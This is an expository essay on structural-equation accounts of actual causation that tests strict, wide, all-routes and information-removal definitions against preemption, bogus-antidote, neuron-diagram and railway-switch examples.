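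Encouraged by this success, Halpern treated other puzzles the same way. In one, from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a bulb has two batteries and a switch that connects it to one or the other. Both batteries are in place and the switch points right. The wide test counts the disconnected left battery as a cause of the light, because the test lets us turn the switch left, and the light then depends on that battery. Halpern adds a variable for whether the left battery lights the bulb. Its actual value is 0, and turning the switch left would change that, so the left battery no longer counts as a cause.

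Halpern concedes that the new variable need not correspond to anything in the circuit, but also holds that anyone who adds a variable must be able to make sense of intervening on it. Halpern suggests that a faulty connection could keep this one at 0. Billy's rock hitting the window is a better precedent for adding a variable, because it is an ordinary event that a gust of wind could prevent.

### A variable with three values

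One weakness of N is that it does not distinguish between two ways Billy's rock can fail to hit. N is 0 if Billy never throws, and it is also 0 if he throws but the window is already broken when his rock arrives, which is what happened.

The ambiguity matters when the strict test holds N at 0 and removes Suzy's throw. Billy still throws, and Suzy's rock does not break the window, so N can be 0 only if Billy's rock misses for some new reason, such as the gust of wind. N keeps the same value, even though something different happens to Billy's rock.

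A variable with three values keeps the two situations apart. Call it R:

- R = 0 if no rock of Billy's reaches the place where the window stands;
- R = 1 if his rock gets there and finds the window already shattered;
- R = 2 if his rock hits the window.

Since Billy's rock meets an intact window only if Suzy does not throw, the equations become

R = Y(2 − X)
Z = 1 if X = 1 or R is at least 1; otherwise Z = 0

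The actual value of R is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. If only Billy throws, R is 2, and if he does not throw, R is 0. The model correctly determines whether the window breaks in all four combinations of throws.

If we hold R at 1 and set X to 0, the window is still already shattered when Billy's rock arrives, so Z is still 1, even though Suzy's rock didn't shatter it. Her throw therefore fails the strict test. Billy's throw also fails, because the window shatters without it when X is 1, so the test again finds no cause.

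Suzy's throw still counts as a cause under the wide test. We may set R to 0, as if no rock of Billy's had arrived, because the window shatters anyway when X is 1. If we then set X to 0, the window stays whole. Billy's throw does not count as a cause. His route runs through R, and removing Suzy's throw would change R from 1 to 2, which is not allowed under the test. Anyone who relies on the wide test, as Blanchard and Schaffer do, can therefore replace N with R and keep both verdicts.

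The modified definition does worse. Changing X alone leaves Z at 1 whether we hold R at 1 or let it rise to 2, but changing X and Y together makes both R and Z 0. The two throws together are again a smallest set, so Billy's throw is still part of a cause.

These failures depend on what happens when R = 1 and X = 0, and that combination is open to question. If R = 1 means that the window is already *shattered* when Billy's rock arrives, then R = 1 logically includes the shattering, and R and Z do not stand for distinct events. If it means only that his rock hits no glass, the window need not be broken, since somebody might have slid it open. In that case Z should be 0, and Suzy's throw passes the strict test.

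Separating the times avoids the difficulty. Let W be 1 if the window is already broken when Billy's rock is due, let Z be 1 if it is broken a little later, and let R = 1 mean only that his rock arrives and meets no glass. Then

W = X
R = Y(2 − W)
Z = 1 if W = 1 or R = 2; otherwise Z = 0

Holding R at 1 and setting X to 0 makes W = 0 and Z = 0. These values describe Billy's rock passing through an open, unbroken window. Suzy's throw is a cause under the strict test, and Billy's is not. W and Z are still distinct, since a broken pane stays broken only if nobody replaces it. So removing the ambiguity in N does not by itself make Suzy's throw fail the strict test. Her throw fails only if R describes both what Billy's rock does and what has already happened to the window.

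### "Not neutralised"

The neutralisation variable in the coffee story has the same ambiguity. "No neutralisation" covers both a cup without antidote and a cup with antidote but no poison, like the king's. When a test holds N at 0 and adds the poison, the result is a third kind of cup, in which both substances are present but do not react.

We can give this variable three values too. R is 0 if there is no antidote, 1 if the antidote meets no poison, and 2 if it neutralises some. The equations are the same as in the rock model that includes R but not W. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee, but R stays at 1 because a servant has already replaced it. The king lives, so the assassin's restraint fails the strict test. Many readers will welcome this result, since the king seemed never to have been in danger, but the same calculation also keeps Suzy's throw from counting as a cause.

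| Test | Suzy's throw, or the assassin's restraint | Billy's throw, or the antidote |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, with N | Cause | Not a cause |
| Strict, with R | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Wide, with N | Cause | Not a cause |
| Wide, with R | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified, with N | Cause | Not part of any cause |
| Modified, with R | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

Adding W does not distinguish the stories either. In the coffee story, W would be 1 if the cup is free of poison. If the cup contains poison but the antidote never reaches it, perhaps because the poison has settled at the bottom, the king dies, so the restraint again passes the strict test, as Suzy's throw did.

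### The new pair

With N included, late preemption and the antidote case have the same equations and the same actual values.

| Variable | The window | The coffee |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Suzy throws | The assassin adds no poison |
| Y = 1 | Billy throws | The bodyguard adds antidote |
| N = 0 | Billy's rock does not hit | No neutralisation takes place |
| Z = 1 | The window shatters | The king survives |

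With N added, the bodyguard's antidote no longer has the same role in its model as Billy's throw when the two rocks arrive together. It now has the same role as Billy's throw when his rock arrives late. This is not a problem, because neither the antidote nor the late throw seems to be a cause. The window was already broken when Billy's rock arrived, and there was no poison for the antidote to neutralise.

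Suzy's throw and the assassin's restraint match less well, because the throw is clearly a cause and the restraint is a doubtful one. Halpern writes that most people count Suzy's throw as a cause but not the assassin's restraint. This may be a slip, since he begins the passage by asking about the bodyguard. In the same passage he recommends the neutralisation variable as arguably the better solution. If he meant what he wrote about the restraint, that variable solves only half the problem, because the restraint still comes out as a cause.

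Adding another variable to distinguish the cases does not look promising. We could add one for the flight of Suzy's rock, but we could also add one for the coffee remaining clean, and the two would have the same place in the equations. The more obvious difference is that Suzy acted and the assassin refrained from acting.

Suppose instead that the assassin doesn't lose her nerve, but a guard stops her at the door. Let X = 1 mean that the guard intervenes. The antidote is in the cup as before, so the equations and values are the same. Yet it is easier to say that the guard saved the king than that the assassin did, even though the antidote would have saved him anyway. There is still some hesitation about the guard, unlike with Suzy.

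For the original coffee story, Halpern also considers an explanation based on normality. To show that the king's survival depends on the assassin holding back, we have to imagine a poisoning, which is less normal than what happened. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a world where poisoning was frequent or accepted. If people in that world readily said that the king lived because the assassin held back, their judgment would differ from ours even though every equation stayed the same.

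## A threat created and removed by the same event

In a second coffee story, the antidote does have poison to counteract. The bodyguard accidentally spills antidote into the king's coffee, and the assassin sees it happen. She is obliged to poison the king but does not want to kill him, so she poisons the coffee now that it is safe to do so. The king drinks it and survives. McDonald calls this case bogus antidote. The antidote stopped the poison from killing the king, but the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee if the antidote had not been there.

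In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) uses the term "short circuit" for an arrangement in which one event both creates a threat to an outcome and removes it.

The coffee story comes from a less innocent version by Hitchcock. An assistant bodyguard who is up for promotion wants to look as though he has foiled an assassination. He puts a harmless antidote in the victim's coffee, and a friend adds poison after making sure the antidote is there. Hitchcock named the example "Counterexample to Hitchcock" because it counts against the strict route test of 2001. Many people have the intuition that the antidote did not cause the victim to survive. Some have the opposite intuition, and many have no clear one.

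### One model for Billy and the assassin

The standby version of the rock story, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not, is a case of early preemption. With X for her throw, Y for his and Z for the shattering, its equations are

Y = 1 − X
Z = max(X, Y)

and X = 1, so Y = 0 and Z = 1.

In the coffee case, let X be 1 if antidote goes into the cup, Y be 1 if the assassin does *not* poison it, and Z be 1 if the king survives. The assassin adds poison if and only if she has seen the antidote, so Y = 1 − X. The king survives if there is antidote or no poison, so Z = max(X, Y). The actual values of X, Y and Z are again 1, 0 and 1.

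| Variable | The window | The coffee |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | Suzy throws | Antidote goes into the cup |
| Y = 0 | Billy does not throw | The assassin adds poison |
| Z = 1 | The window shatters | The king survives |

The king's survival does not depend on the antidote, since without it the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee. But the antidote counts as a cause under the strict route test, by the same calculation that made Suzy's throw a cause, with Y held at 0 and X set to 0. The wide route test and the modified definition give the same result, since both allow us to hold Y at its actual value.

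Holding Y at 0 was easy to accept in Suzy's case. In the antidote case, it means supposing that the assassin poisons a cup with no antidote in it. The king would have died in that situation, but the assassin made sure it would never arise.

### A neutralisation that did happen

The neutralisation variable N kept the antidote from counting as a cause when the cup held no poison. Adding it to the model of bogus antidote gives

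Y = 1 − X
N = min(X, 1 − Y)
Z = max(N, Y)

The actual values are X = 1, Y = 0, N = 1 and Z = 1. This model differs from the model of the window because it has a fourth variable and X no longer appears in the equation for Z.

The antidote is still a cause under the strict test, the wide test and the modified definition, because if we hold Y at 0 and set X to 0, both N and Z fall to 0. Lewis's chains of dependence give the same result, since the neutralisation depends on the antidote and, with the poison already in the cup, the king's survival depends on the neutralisation. N was 0 in the earlier story but is 1 here, because the antidote now neutralises the poison.

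Blanchard and Schaffer accept that the enlarged model still gives what they regard as the wrong verdict. As McDonald presents their position, the model is now good enough and the test is at fault. Since the two stories no longer share a model, a better test might count Suzy's throw as a cause without counting the antidote. They also have a reason to include N that does not depend on the verdict, since N lets the model represent an antidote that fails. If we hold N at 0, the king dies when X is 1, because the assassin trusts the antidote and adds her poison, and lives when X is 0, because she adds none. A defective antidote would have caused his death. Blanchard and Schaffer think this possibility explains why it sounds odd to say that the antidote caused him to survive.

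But Suzy's throw carries the same risk. If her rock had missed, the window would have survived, whereas if she had not thrown, Billy would have thrown and broken it. People still readily call her throw a cause.

A small change to the rock story also undoes the separation. Billy now stands nearer the window than Suzy, so if both threw, his rock would get there first and hers would hit nothing. He still throws only if she does not. N is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the window, which requires that she throws and Billy doesn't. Then N = min(X, 1 − Y) and Z = max(N, Y), with X = 1, Y = 0, N = 1 and Z = 1. The coffee story *with* neutralisation has the same equations and values. But Suzy's throw is as clear a cause as before, because where Billy stands makes no difference to what she did. So no test that uses only this model can separate the two stories. Blanchard and Schaffer would need another variable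 as well as another test.

### Saying that the antidote was a cause

Beckers and Joost Vennekens concluded instead in 2018 that the antidote was a cause of the king's survival, which would mean the tests were right. McDonald is sympathetic. The claim that the spill caused the king to survive "doesn't seem so wrong" once it is clear that the equations hold only if the bodyguard spills enough of the right antidote to counteract whatever the assassin adds.

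This helps readers who were worried about a weak antidote more than those who were worried that there would otherwise have been no poison.

McDonald takes a second suggestion from Blanchard and Schaffer, that people may resist the causal claim because of what it implies about responsibility. Saying that the bodyguard's act caused the king to survive would normally give the bodyguard some credit. Here the same act also created the only danger, so the bodyguard deserves no credit. People may then deny the causal claim when they only mean to withhold the credit.

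The suggestion fits Hitchcock's scheming assistant, who deserves no credit for a rescue he staged. It fits McDonald's version less well, because there the bodyguard added the antidote by accident. Suppose an unrelated enemy had already poisoned the cup and the bodyguard then clumsily spilled antidote into it. We would readily say that the spill saved the king. This causal judgment differs from the one about McDonald's version, even though the bodyguard deserves about the same amount of praise in both cases.

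Perhaps the reluctance concerns benefit more than credit. The antidote in his coffee left the king no better off, and "it caused him to survive" suggests that it did. But to say he is no better off is only to say that his survival doesn't depend on the antidote, and the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw either. Someone who accounts for the judgment this way still has to explain why the lack of dependence counts against calling the antidote a cause but not against calling Suzy's throw one.

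Hitchcock's rule about defaults separates the two cases. If the bodyguard does nothing, the assassin does nothing and the king goes on living, so defaults lead only to defaults. In such a network, the rule makes plain dependence decisive, and the antidote is not a cause. If Suzy does nothing, Billy throws, which is a departure from the default. The rule then does not settle the case, and the strict test can count her throw as a cause. Informally, Hitchcock says that a genuine preventer is independent of the threat it counters, whereas the antidote was the source of the threat. Hitchcock also suggests that the rule and the strict test each capture something in how people think about causes, so opinion divides where the two conflict. That would fit the reported reactions, which are mixed for the antidote but not for Suzy's throw.

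McDonald concedes that theories with defaults or norms keep an advantage here for anyone firmly convinced that the antidote was not a cause. McDonald adds that this may be the only advantage that one such theory, Dmitri Gallow's from 2021, has over an approach based on including the right variables.

### A poisoning that keeps the victim alive

Hitchcock describes another short circuit, where the causal claim is harder to accept than the claim that the antidote was a cause in bogus antidote. An assassin poisons the coffee, and a bodyguard responds by adding antidote, which she would not otherwise have done. The victim survives. The poisoning caused the bodyguard to act, and her action caused the victim to survive, but most people deny that the poisoning caused him to survive. Lewis accepted that it did, because he held that a cause of a cause is always a cause.

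Let X be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, F be 1 if the bodyguard adds antidote, and Z be 1 if the victim survives. Then F = X and Z = max(1 − X, F), and in the actual case all three variables are 1. The strict test gives the popular answer, that the poisoning did not cause the survival. If we set X to 0, the victim survives whether we hold F at 1, so that the coffee contains only antidote, or let F respond, so that it contains neither antidote nor poison.

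Now add a variable for an ordinary intermediate state. Let Y be 1 if there is no poison in the cup a moment after the assassin has had the chance to pour it. The equations become

F = X
Y = 1 − X
Z = max(F, Y)

If we hold Y at 0, so that the poison is in the cup, and set X to 0, so that nobody poured it, the bodyguard sees no poisoning and does nothing. F then falls to 0 and the victim dies, so the poisoning now counts as a cause of survival. Hitchcock notes that adding a variable causes this problem for the strict test. McDonald considers it harmless to leave out intermediate steps that replace a direct influence entirely, as Y does, yet the verdict here depends on whether we leave Y out.

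The new equations are also those of early preemption with Suzy's rock in flight. If X is Suzy's throw, F her rock in the air, Y Billy's throw and Z the shattering, every equation and every value is the same. The poisoning corresponds to Suzy's throw. This pair is better evidence of a problem than bogus antidote is, because more people deny that the poisoning caused the victim's survival than deny that the antidote did. Anyone who replies that the antidote was a cause should be ready to say the same about the poisoning.

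Another of Hitchcock's examples makes the role of defaults less clear. An assassin gives a victim one dose of poison, and a bodyguard neutralises it with just enough antidote. This prompts a second assassin to add more poison, and the victim dies. Hitchcock thinks most people would deny that the antidote caused the death. With X for the antidote, F for the second dose, Y for the first dose remaining active and Z for the death, the equations and values are the same as before. But here something out of the ordinary does happen, since the antidote leads to a death through a further poisoning. Hitchcock's rule does not settle the case, because the first dose kills the victim if everyone after the first assassin does nothing. Under the strict test, the antidote then counts as a cause of the death. A defender of defaults can point out that the first dose was already in the coffee and would have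 stayed active by itself, whereas Billy's throw had yet to begin, but under Hitchcock's rule that difference does not change the verdict.

### Who stands ready

The equation Y = 1 − X holds in the window case only because Billy is there with a rock, and in the bogus antidote case only because the assassin is there with poison. The models leave out both facts. Let R be 1 if Billy stands ready in the window case, and likewise if the assassin stands ready in the antidote case.

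Billy throws if he is ready and Suzy doesn't throw, so at the window

Y = R(1 − X).

The assassin adds poison if she is ready and there is antidote. Since Y = 1 means that she adds none, in the coffee

Y = 1 − RX.

Z = max(X, Y) in both, as before, and R is actually 1.

| R, X | Y at the window | Y in the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (actual) | 0: Billy does not throw | 0: poison |
| 1, 0 | 1: Billy throws | 1: no poison |
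| 0, 1 | 0: Billy does not throw | 1: no poison |
| 0, 0 | 0: Billy does not throw | 1: no poison |

The columns agree when R is 1, which is why the smaller models matched, but they disagree when R is 0. Three of the four combinations give Y its actual value in the window case, and only one does in the coffee case. Relabelling cannot change this count, so the models are not isomorphic.

This change alone does not alter the verdicts. R lies off the direct route from X to Z, and we can still hold R at 1 and Y at 0, so Suzy's throw and the antidote both remain causes under all three tests. But some other test might now distinguish them, and one is not hard to construct. Hitchcock mentions in a footnote that an adequate account would let several paths between two variables count together as one route. Counting all the paths together gives an *all-routes test*, on which C caused E if E depends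 on C once we set the variables that lie on no route between them to values that leave everything on those routes unchanged. We no longer hold Y fixed when we change X, because Y lies on a route from X to Z.

In the window case, setting R to 0 sends Billy home. He wasn't throwing, so Y stays at 0 and the window still shatters. With Billy gone, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, which is therefore a cause. In the coffee case, setting R to 0 sends the assassin home, which removes the poison from the cup and changes Y from 0 to 1, so the test does not permit this setting. With R at 1, the king lives whether or not there is antidote, so the antidote is not a cause.

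Most people are said to prefer these verdicts, which don't rely on defaults. They also have an intuitive basis. Suzy's throw would determine what happens to the window if there were no backup, whereas the king would be safe without anyone's help if there were no assassin.

Unfortunately, the result depends on which people we include in the model, even absent ones. Suppose the king has a second enemy who would poison the coffee without checking for antidote, but who stayed at home today. Let V be 1 if this second assassin stays at home and 0 otherwise, and assume the first assassin is ready to act. The coffee is free of poison if the second assassin stays at home and there is no antidote to prompt the first, so Y = V(1 − X). This is the window's equation with R renamed. The all-routes test lets us set V to 0, since the coffee contains poison and the king survives either way. The king's life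 then depends on the antidote, so the antidote is a cause again. It is hard to believe that an enemy who stayed at home could make it one.

Including both assassins does not help, because the window example has a matching detail, which is whether Billy is watching Suzy. Let W be 1 if he is. If he weren't watching, he would not see her throw and would throw regardless.

| | Equation for Y | Actual values |
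|---|---|---|
| The window | Y = R(1 − WX) | Billy is ready (R = 1) and watching (W = 1) |
| The coffee | Y = V(1 − RX) | The second assassin stays away (V = 1) and the first is ready (R = 1) |

The models match again. R distinguished the stories only because it represented a different half of the situation in each. Excluding the second assassin as too remote a possibility would make the verdict depend on how far-fetched an extra assassin is, and judging that is close to judging what is normal.

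### Seven neurons

A story can always involve a person it doesn't mention, whereas a neuron diagram shows every neuron there is. Andreas and Günther use five neurons to represent what they call the canonical structure of early preemption, and illustrate it with a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks and Suzy's rock deflects Billy's in mid-flight. Billy's throw has its own neuron, so the model includes the backup's source from the start.

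Hall describes two networks of seven neurons each, one a case of preemption and the other a short circuit. They become the same model once we swap firing and silence for three neurons, D, F and G. The pair below is a reconstruction based on that plan, so its wiring may differ in detail from Hall's drawings.

| Neuron | Backup network | Short-circuit network |
|---|---|---|
| A | fires (1) | fires (1) |
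| C | fires (1) | fires (1) |
| F | fires (1) | silent (0) |
| B | B = C, fires | B = C, fires |
| D | D = F(1 − C), silent | D = max(C, F), fires |
| G | G = max(B, D), fires | G = D(1 − B), silent |
| E | E = AG, fires | E = A(1 − G), fires |

In the backup network, C stimulates B, B stimulates G, and E fires because it receives signals from both G and A. F would have stimulated G through D, but C inhibits D. If C had not fired, F's signal would have reached G and E would have fired anyway. C plays the role of Suzy and F plays the role of Billy.

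In the short-circuit network, A stimulates E, so E would fire even if C did not. C stimulates D, which threatens to stimulate G, and G would stop E from firing. But C also stimulates B, which keeps G silent. F could have started the same threat but does not fire. C corresponds to the antidote that brings on the poison and then neutralises it, and F corresponds to the second assassin, who stayed at home. It seems wrong to say that C's firing caused E to fire, because C only started a threat and stopped it.

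Now recode three neurons in the short-circuit network. Let D′ = 1 − D, F′ = 1 − F and G′ = 1 − G, so that 1 stands for silence in each. Substituting gives

D′ = 1 − max(C, 1 − F′) = F′(1 − C)
G′ = 1 − (1 − D′)(1 − B) = max(B, D′)
E = AG′

and the equation for B is unchanged. The actual values are F′ = 1, D′ = 0 and G′ = 1, with A, B, C and E at 1. These are the equations and the values of the backup network.

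So any test that uses only the equations and values must give the same verdict on C in both networks. The strict test counts C as a cause in both. In the short circuit, the test involves holding D at 1 and stopping C from firing. B then does not fire, G fires, and E does not fire. The all-routes test also counts C as a cause, because we may make F fire, which changes nothing while C is firing, and E then depends on C.

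Hall thinks the problem is that structural equations don't distinguish between a system's default state and departures from it. The pair supports this better than the coffee story does. Neurons deserve no credit, so reluctance to give credit cannot explain the judgment, and the models already include variables for the sources of both the backup and the threat. But there isn't much evidence about the judgment itself. People who readily say that Suzy broke the window may have no firm view about whether C is a cause in the short circuit.

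Adding defaults is not always enough either. If silence is every neuron's default, Hitchcock's rule gives no verdict on the short circuit, because E departs from its default by firing even when G is silent. The strict test then applies, and it counts C as a cause. The rule gives the wanted verdict only if we treat firing as E's default, as we treated survival as the king's. One could defend this on the grounds that A fires all along, but then E's default comes from its situation and not simply from the convention that neurons rest unless stimulated. Hall built a separate theory on this distinction.

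### More variables for the neurons

A defender of structure can look for something that the seven variables leave out, such as the strength of the signal each neuron receives, counting 1 for every stimulation and −1 for every inhibition. In the backup network, D receives F − C, whose actual value is 0. In the short circuit, it receives C + F, whose actual value is 1. But since F = 1 − F′, the second total is 1 − (F′ − C), so relabelling the totals makes the two agree for every combination of C and F. The totals for G and E match by the same reasoning, so the networks remain isomorphic under this finer description of the input.

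Variables that represent whether one signal blocks another do better at first. In the backup network, let K be 1 if C's signal blocks F's signal on its way to D. In the short circuit, let L be 1 if B's signal blocks D's signal on its way to G.

| Network | Blocking | Revised equation |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | K = CF | D = F(1 − K) |
| Short circuit | L = BD | G = D(1 − L) |

K and L are both actually 1. The networks now differ, since F feeds into two other variables in the backup network but only one in the short circuit. As in the coffee example, though, a blocking that actually occurs doesn't count against the neuron behind it. C is still a cause in both networks under the strict test, the wide test and the modified definition.

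The all-routes test changes only the verdict on the backup network, which was already correct. To show that E depends on C in that network, we had to silence F. Silencing F now changes K from 1 to 0, because there is no longer a signal to block. K lies on a route from C to E, so the test rules out silencing F, and C, the preempting neuron, no longer counts as a cause of E. In the short circuit, making F fire still changes nothing on the routes from C to E, so C, the short-circuiting neuron, is still wrongly counted as a cause. Suzy also stops counting as a cause if we give Billy's standing down a variable separate from his not throwing.

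These trials are far from exhaustive, so some other variable might do better. But the most obvious difference between the two diagrams is that C stimulates D in one and inhibits it in the other, and describing that takes no new variable. The recoding erases this difference because, in the equations, stimulating a neuron to fire is the same as inhibiting it from being silent. To insist that they differ is to treat firing as an event and silence as the absence of one.

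## A railway switch and a backup that was not needed

In an example from Hall, an engineer stands by a switch where a railway line divides in two. She sets the switch to send an approaching train down the left track. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train reaches the station at exactly the time it would have by the right track. The engineer's act determines which track the train takes, but the train would have arrived anyway. Philosophers call this kind of case switching.

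Setting the switch caused the train to take the left track, but many people deny that it caused the train to arrive. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, lists this among the widely shared judgments that a theory of causation should respect. Another is that someone whose action leads to an outcome is a cause of it, even if a backup was waiting to act in their place.

Let X be 1 if the switch points left, L be 1 if the train runs on the left track, R be 1 if it runs on the right track, and Z be 1 if it arrives. Then

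L = X
R = 1 − X
Z = max(L, R)

with X = 1, L = 1, R = 0 and Z = 1. Early preemption, in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not, has the same equations and values.

| Variable | The railway | The window |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | The switch points left | Suzy throws |
| L = 1 | The train runs on the left track | Suzy's rock flies |
| R = 0 | The train does not run on the right track | Billy does not throw |
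| Z = 1 | The train arrives | The window shatters |

The switch corresponds to Suzy's throw, and nearly everyone agrees that Suzy broke the window. Both the switch and the throw are causes under the strict test, the wide test and the modified definition, because holding R at 0 and setting X to 0 makes L and Z 0. On the railway, this means supposing that the engineer sends the train to the right and the train somehow fails to run there.

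### The train's approach

Under these equations a train arrives whatever the engineer does, even on a day without trains. Let T be 1 if a train approaches. Neither track can carry a train unless one comes, so

L = TX
R = T(1 − X)
Z = max(L, R)

and T is actually 1. If B is 1 when Billy stands ready, the window's equations are

L = X
R = B(1 − X)
Z = max(L, R)

The train's approach affects both tracks, whereas Billy's readiness affects only his own throw. If no train approaches, none arrives, but Suzy can still break the window when Billy isn't ready. The train arrives in two of the four combinations of T and X, and the window shatters in three of the four combinations of B and X, so no relabelling makes these models match.

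The two models are no longer isomorphic, but the switch still counts as a cause under all three tests. T and R both lie off the route from X through L to Z, so we can leave T at 1 and still hold R at 0. Setting X to 0 then stops the train from arriving. With the larger model, a test could give the two stories different verdicts, but these three do not.

The all-routes test, which treats every path from X to Z as part of one route, does distinguish the two cases. In the railway case, we can no longer hold R fixed, so T is the only variable left to adjust. Setting T to 0 would change L, which is not allowed under this test. With T at 1, the train arrives by one track or the other, so the switch is not a cause. In the window case, we can still set B to 0, so Suzy's throw remains a cause.

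### One track variable or two

Halpern and Pearl (2005) considered a smaller model in which a single variable K records which track the train takes. K is "left" if X is 1 and "right" if X is 0, and the train arrives either way. This model has no separate variable for the right track, so no test can hold that track empty while sending the train towards it, and the switch is therefore not a cause.

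Halpern and Pearl accepted both verdicts, each for its own model. Two track variables represent separate mechanisms, either of which can fail while the other works, so the model can include a case where the engineer sends the train left and the left track is out of order. A single variable with only the values "left" and "right" cannot represent that case. Halpern and Pearl argued that the possibility of such failures makes the switch a cause in the two-variable model.

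Their argument fits a general view of modelling that Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) defend in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. On this view, the choice of variables is partly subjective, but the world determines the right equations once someone has chosen them. A modeller must still be able to justify the choice, much as a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must defend a model of the accident in court. A real chance that one track will fail seems a good reason to use two variables.

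Hall replied that one variable can express the same malfunctions if it has enough values, and used one with nine. Four are enough for the equations above: K can be "left only", "right only", "both" or "neither". If the engineer sends the train left and the left track fails, K is "neither" and the train does not arrive. This model represents the malfunction, but the switch is still not a cause under any of the three tests, because K lies on the only route from X to Z. If we set X to 0 and let K respond, the train arrives by the right track, and if we hold K at "left only", it arrives by the left. So the possibility of malfunction does not by itself make the switch a cause. The results of these tests depend on whether we can hold the right track empty separately from the left.

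The extra values also fix a defect in the two-valued version. Gallow counts an equation as correct only if it can produce every value of its variable. With only "left" and "right" available, the equation for Z, the arrival variable, can never produce 0, so the model has no case in which the train fails to arrive.

Hall also replies that the same merging would stop Suzy's throw from being a cause. Let K record whose rock flies at the window. If Suzy throws, K is "Suzy's only". If she does not, K is "Billy's only", and the window shatters either way. Her throw now fails all three tests for the same reason as the switch. Anyone who merges the tracks but keeps the rocks apart needs a reason other than the verdicts they want. The fact that a train can be on only one track at a time does not separate the cases, because Suzy and Billy never both throw in early preemption either.

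### Removing information

Tests of this kind take away the cause and ask whether the effect disappears. Andreas and Günther proposed a definition in 2022 that takes away information instead. It keeps every equation but deletes some of the recorded values, and C is a cause of E if both happened and

- some deletion leaves open whether E happened, and E follows once we put C back, even if we also fix any of the other variables at their actual values;
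- no deletion that leaves E open would let E follow from the *absence* of C.

The clause about actual values rules out cases where C produces E through something that never happened. Billy's readiness, for example, could have produced the shattering only through a throw he did not make.

In the smallest railway model, the train arrives (Z = 1) whether the switch X is 1 or 0. Even if we delete every value, the equations imply that Z is 1, so no deletion leaves the arrival undetermined and the switch is not a cause. By the same calculation, Suzy's throw is not a cause if we leave out Billy's readiness, because the window then shatters whatever she does.

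With the added variables, the definition gives both of the popular verdicts. On the railway, we have to delete T to leave the arrival open. If we then put back X = 1, we know that any train would take the left track, but not that there is a train. The arrival does not follow, so the switch is not a cause. At the window, deleting every value leaves the shattering open, since Suzy might not throw and Billy might not be ready. If we put back X = 1, the shattering follows. Her *not* throwing would make it follow only if we kept the information that Billy was ready, but with that information the window shatters whatever she does, so the shattering would not have been open. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause.

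Some pairs of isomorphic models with different verdicts remain under the definition. Because it counts each of two simultaneous throws as a cause, it must also count the bodyguard's antidote as a cause in the isomorphic three-variable model, as Andreas and Günther acknowledge.

### Production as well as dependence

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, start from Hall's distinction between two things people may mean by causing. One is dependence, and the other is *production*, in which the cause's influence passes to the effect through intermediate steps. Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering does not depend on it.

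It is hard to state a production requirement that counts Suzy's throw as a cause but not the switch. Beckers and Vennekens proposed in 2018 that C causes E only if the alternative to C would not also have produced E. This rules out the switch, since either position produces an arrival. Lee and Bareinboim point out that it also rules out Suzy's throw in late preemption, because Billy's rock would have hit if she had not thrown. Beckers later required only that the alternative would not have produced E along the same path. Billy's rock takes a different path from Suzy's, so her throw is a cause again, but the two tracks are also different paths, so the switch becomes a cause too.

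The new definition has three conditions for C to be a cause of E.

- *Dependence.* E would not have happened if C had taken another value and certain other variables had taken suitable values, actual or not. These must be variables that the change to C does not itself affect, and every one of the changes must be needed.
- *Production.* There is a route from C to E on which every intermediate variable changes too and is itself a cause of E.
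- *Asymmetry.* If C had taken the other value, that value would not have met the first two conditions.

In the railway example, changing X changes both L and R, so we cannot adjust either of them separately. The switch does not affect T. If we set both X and T to 0, no train arrives, but setting T to 0 alone has the same result. X therefore fails the first condition and is not a cause.

In late preemption, the model with a variable N for Billy's rock hitting has N = min(1 − X, Y) and Z = max(X, N), where Y is Billy's throw. Y does not depend on X, so we may set it to 0. The window stays intact if neither child throws, and both changes are needed for this. X affects Z directly, so the condition on intermediate variables is trivially met. The asymmetry condition is also met. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the window, but the shattering would not have depended on her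 not throwing, since her throw would have broken it too. So Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the production condition because it affects Z only through N, and N stays at 0 when we remove both throws.

With this definition, Lee and Bareinboim correctly judge switches, late preemption and simultaneous throws, but in early preemption they reject Suzy's throw as a cause. They treat whatever would have moved Billy to throw as a background factor that we may not adjust, and everything else changes when Suzy's throw does. Their model is then the same as a switch's, and they hold that any definition that rejects either the switch or Suzy's throw as a cause must reject both.

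They offer two ways to recover the usual verdict. One is to specify in the outcome who broke the window, since "Suzy's rock shattered it" plainly depends on Suzy's throw. But if we likewise specify the track in the railway case, "the train arrived by the left track" plainly depends on the switch. Few people denied that the switch caused the train to arrive by that track. The question was why they also say that Suzy caused the window to shatter, with no mention of whose rock did it.

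The other way borrows from the legal doctrine that a voluntary act by another person can break a causal chain. If we treat Billy's conduct as a free choice, we may hold his throw at 0, and the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw. Railway tracks do not act voluntarily, so the doctrine does not make the switch a cause. But if we replace Billy with a catapult that a sensor fires when Suzy fails to throw, Suzy still breaks the window just as clearly, even though the catapult does not act voluntarily either.

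A simpler repair is to list Billy's readiness as an ordinary variable. The equations for early preemption then match those for late preemption, with readiness replacing Billy's throw and his throw replacing N. This makes Suzy's throw a cause again without appealing to free choice.

### Clear tracks and steady air

The drawback of including Billy's readiness is that the switch can be given a model with the same structure. Hitchcock objected in 2009 to models in which the switch is the only influence on a track, because real events always have more than one influence. The right track, for example, could have carried the train only if it was clear. Let G be 1 if it was clear and 0 if not. If we again take the train for granted, R = G(1 − X), which is the equation for Billy's throw with G in place of his readiness. Beckers and Vennekens, among others, observed that switching and early preemption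 are then indistinguishable. Under the two recent definitions, Suzy's throw is a cause in this model, so the switch is too.

Andreas and Günther reply that the critics have added only half of what their own objection requires. If the right track had to be clear, so did the left. Let H be 1 if the left track is clear. Then

L = min(X, H)
R = min(1 − X, G)
Z = max(L, R)

and X, H and G are all 1. If we delete everything except H, the arrival is open, and the train arrives once we put back X = 1. But if we delete everything except G, the arrival is also open, and the train arrives once we suppose that the switch points right. The absence of C would also produce E, so the switch is not a cause.

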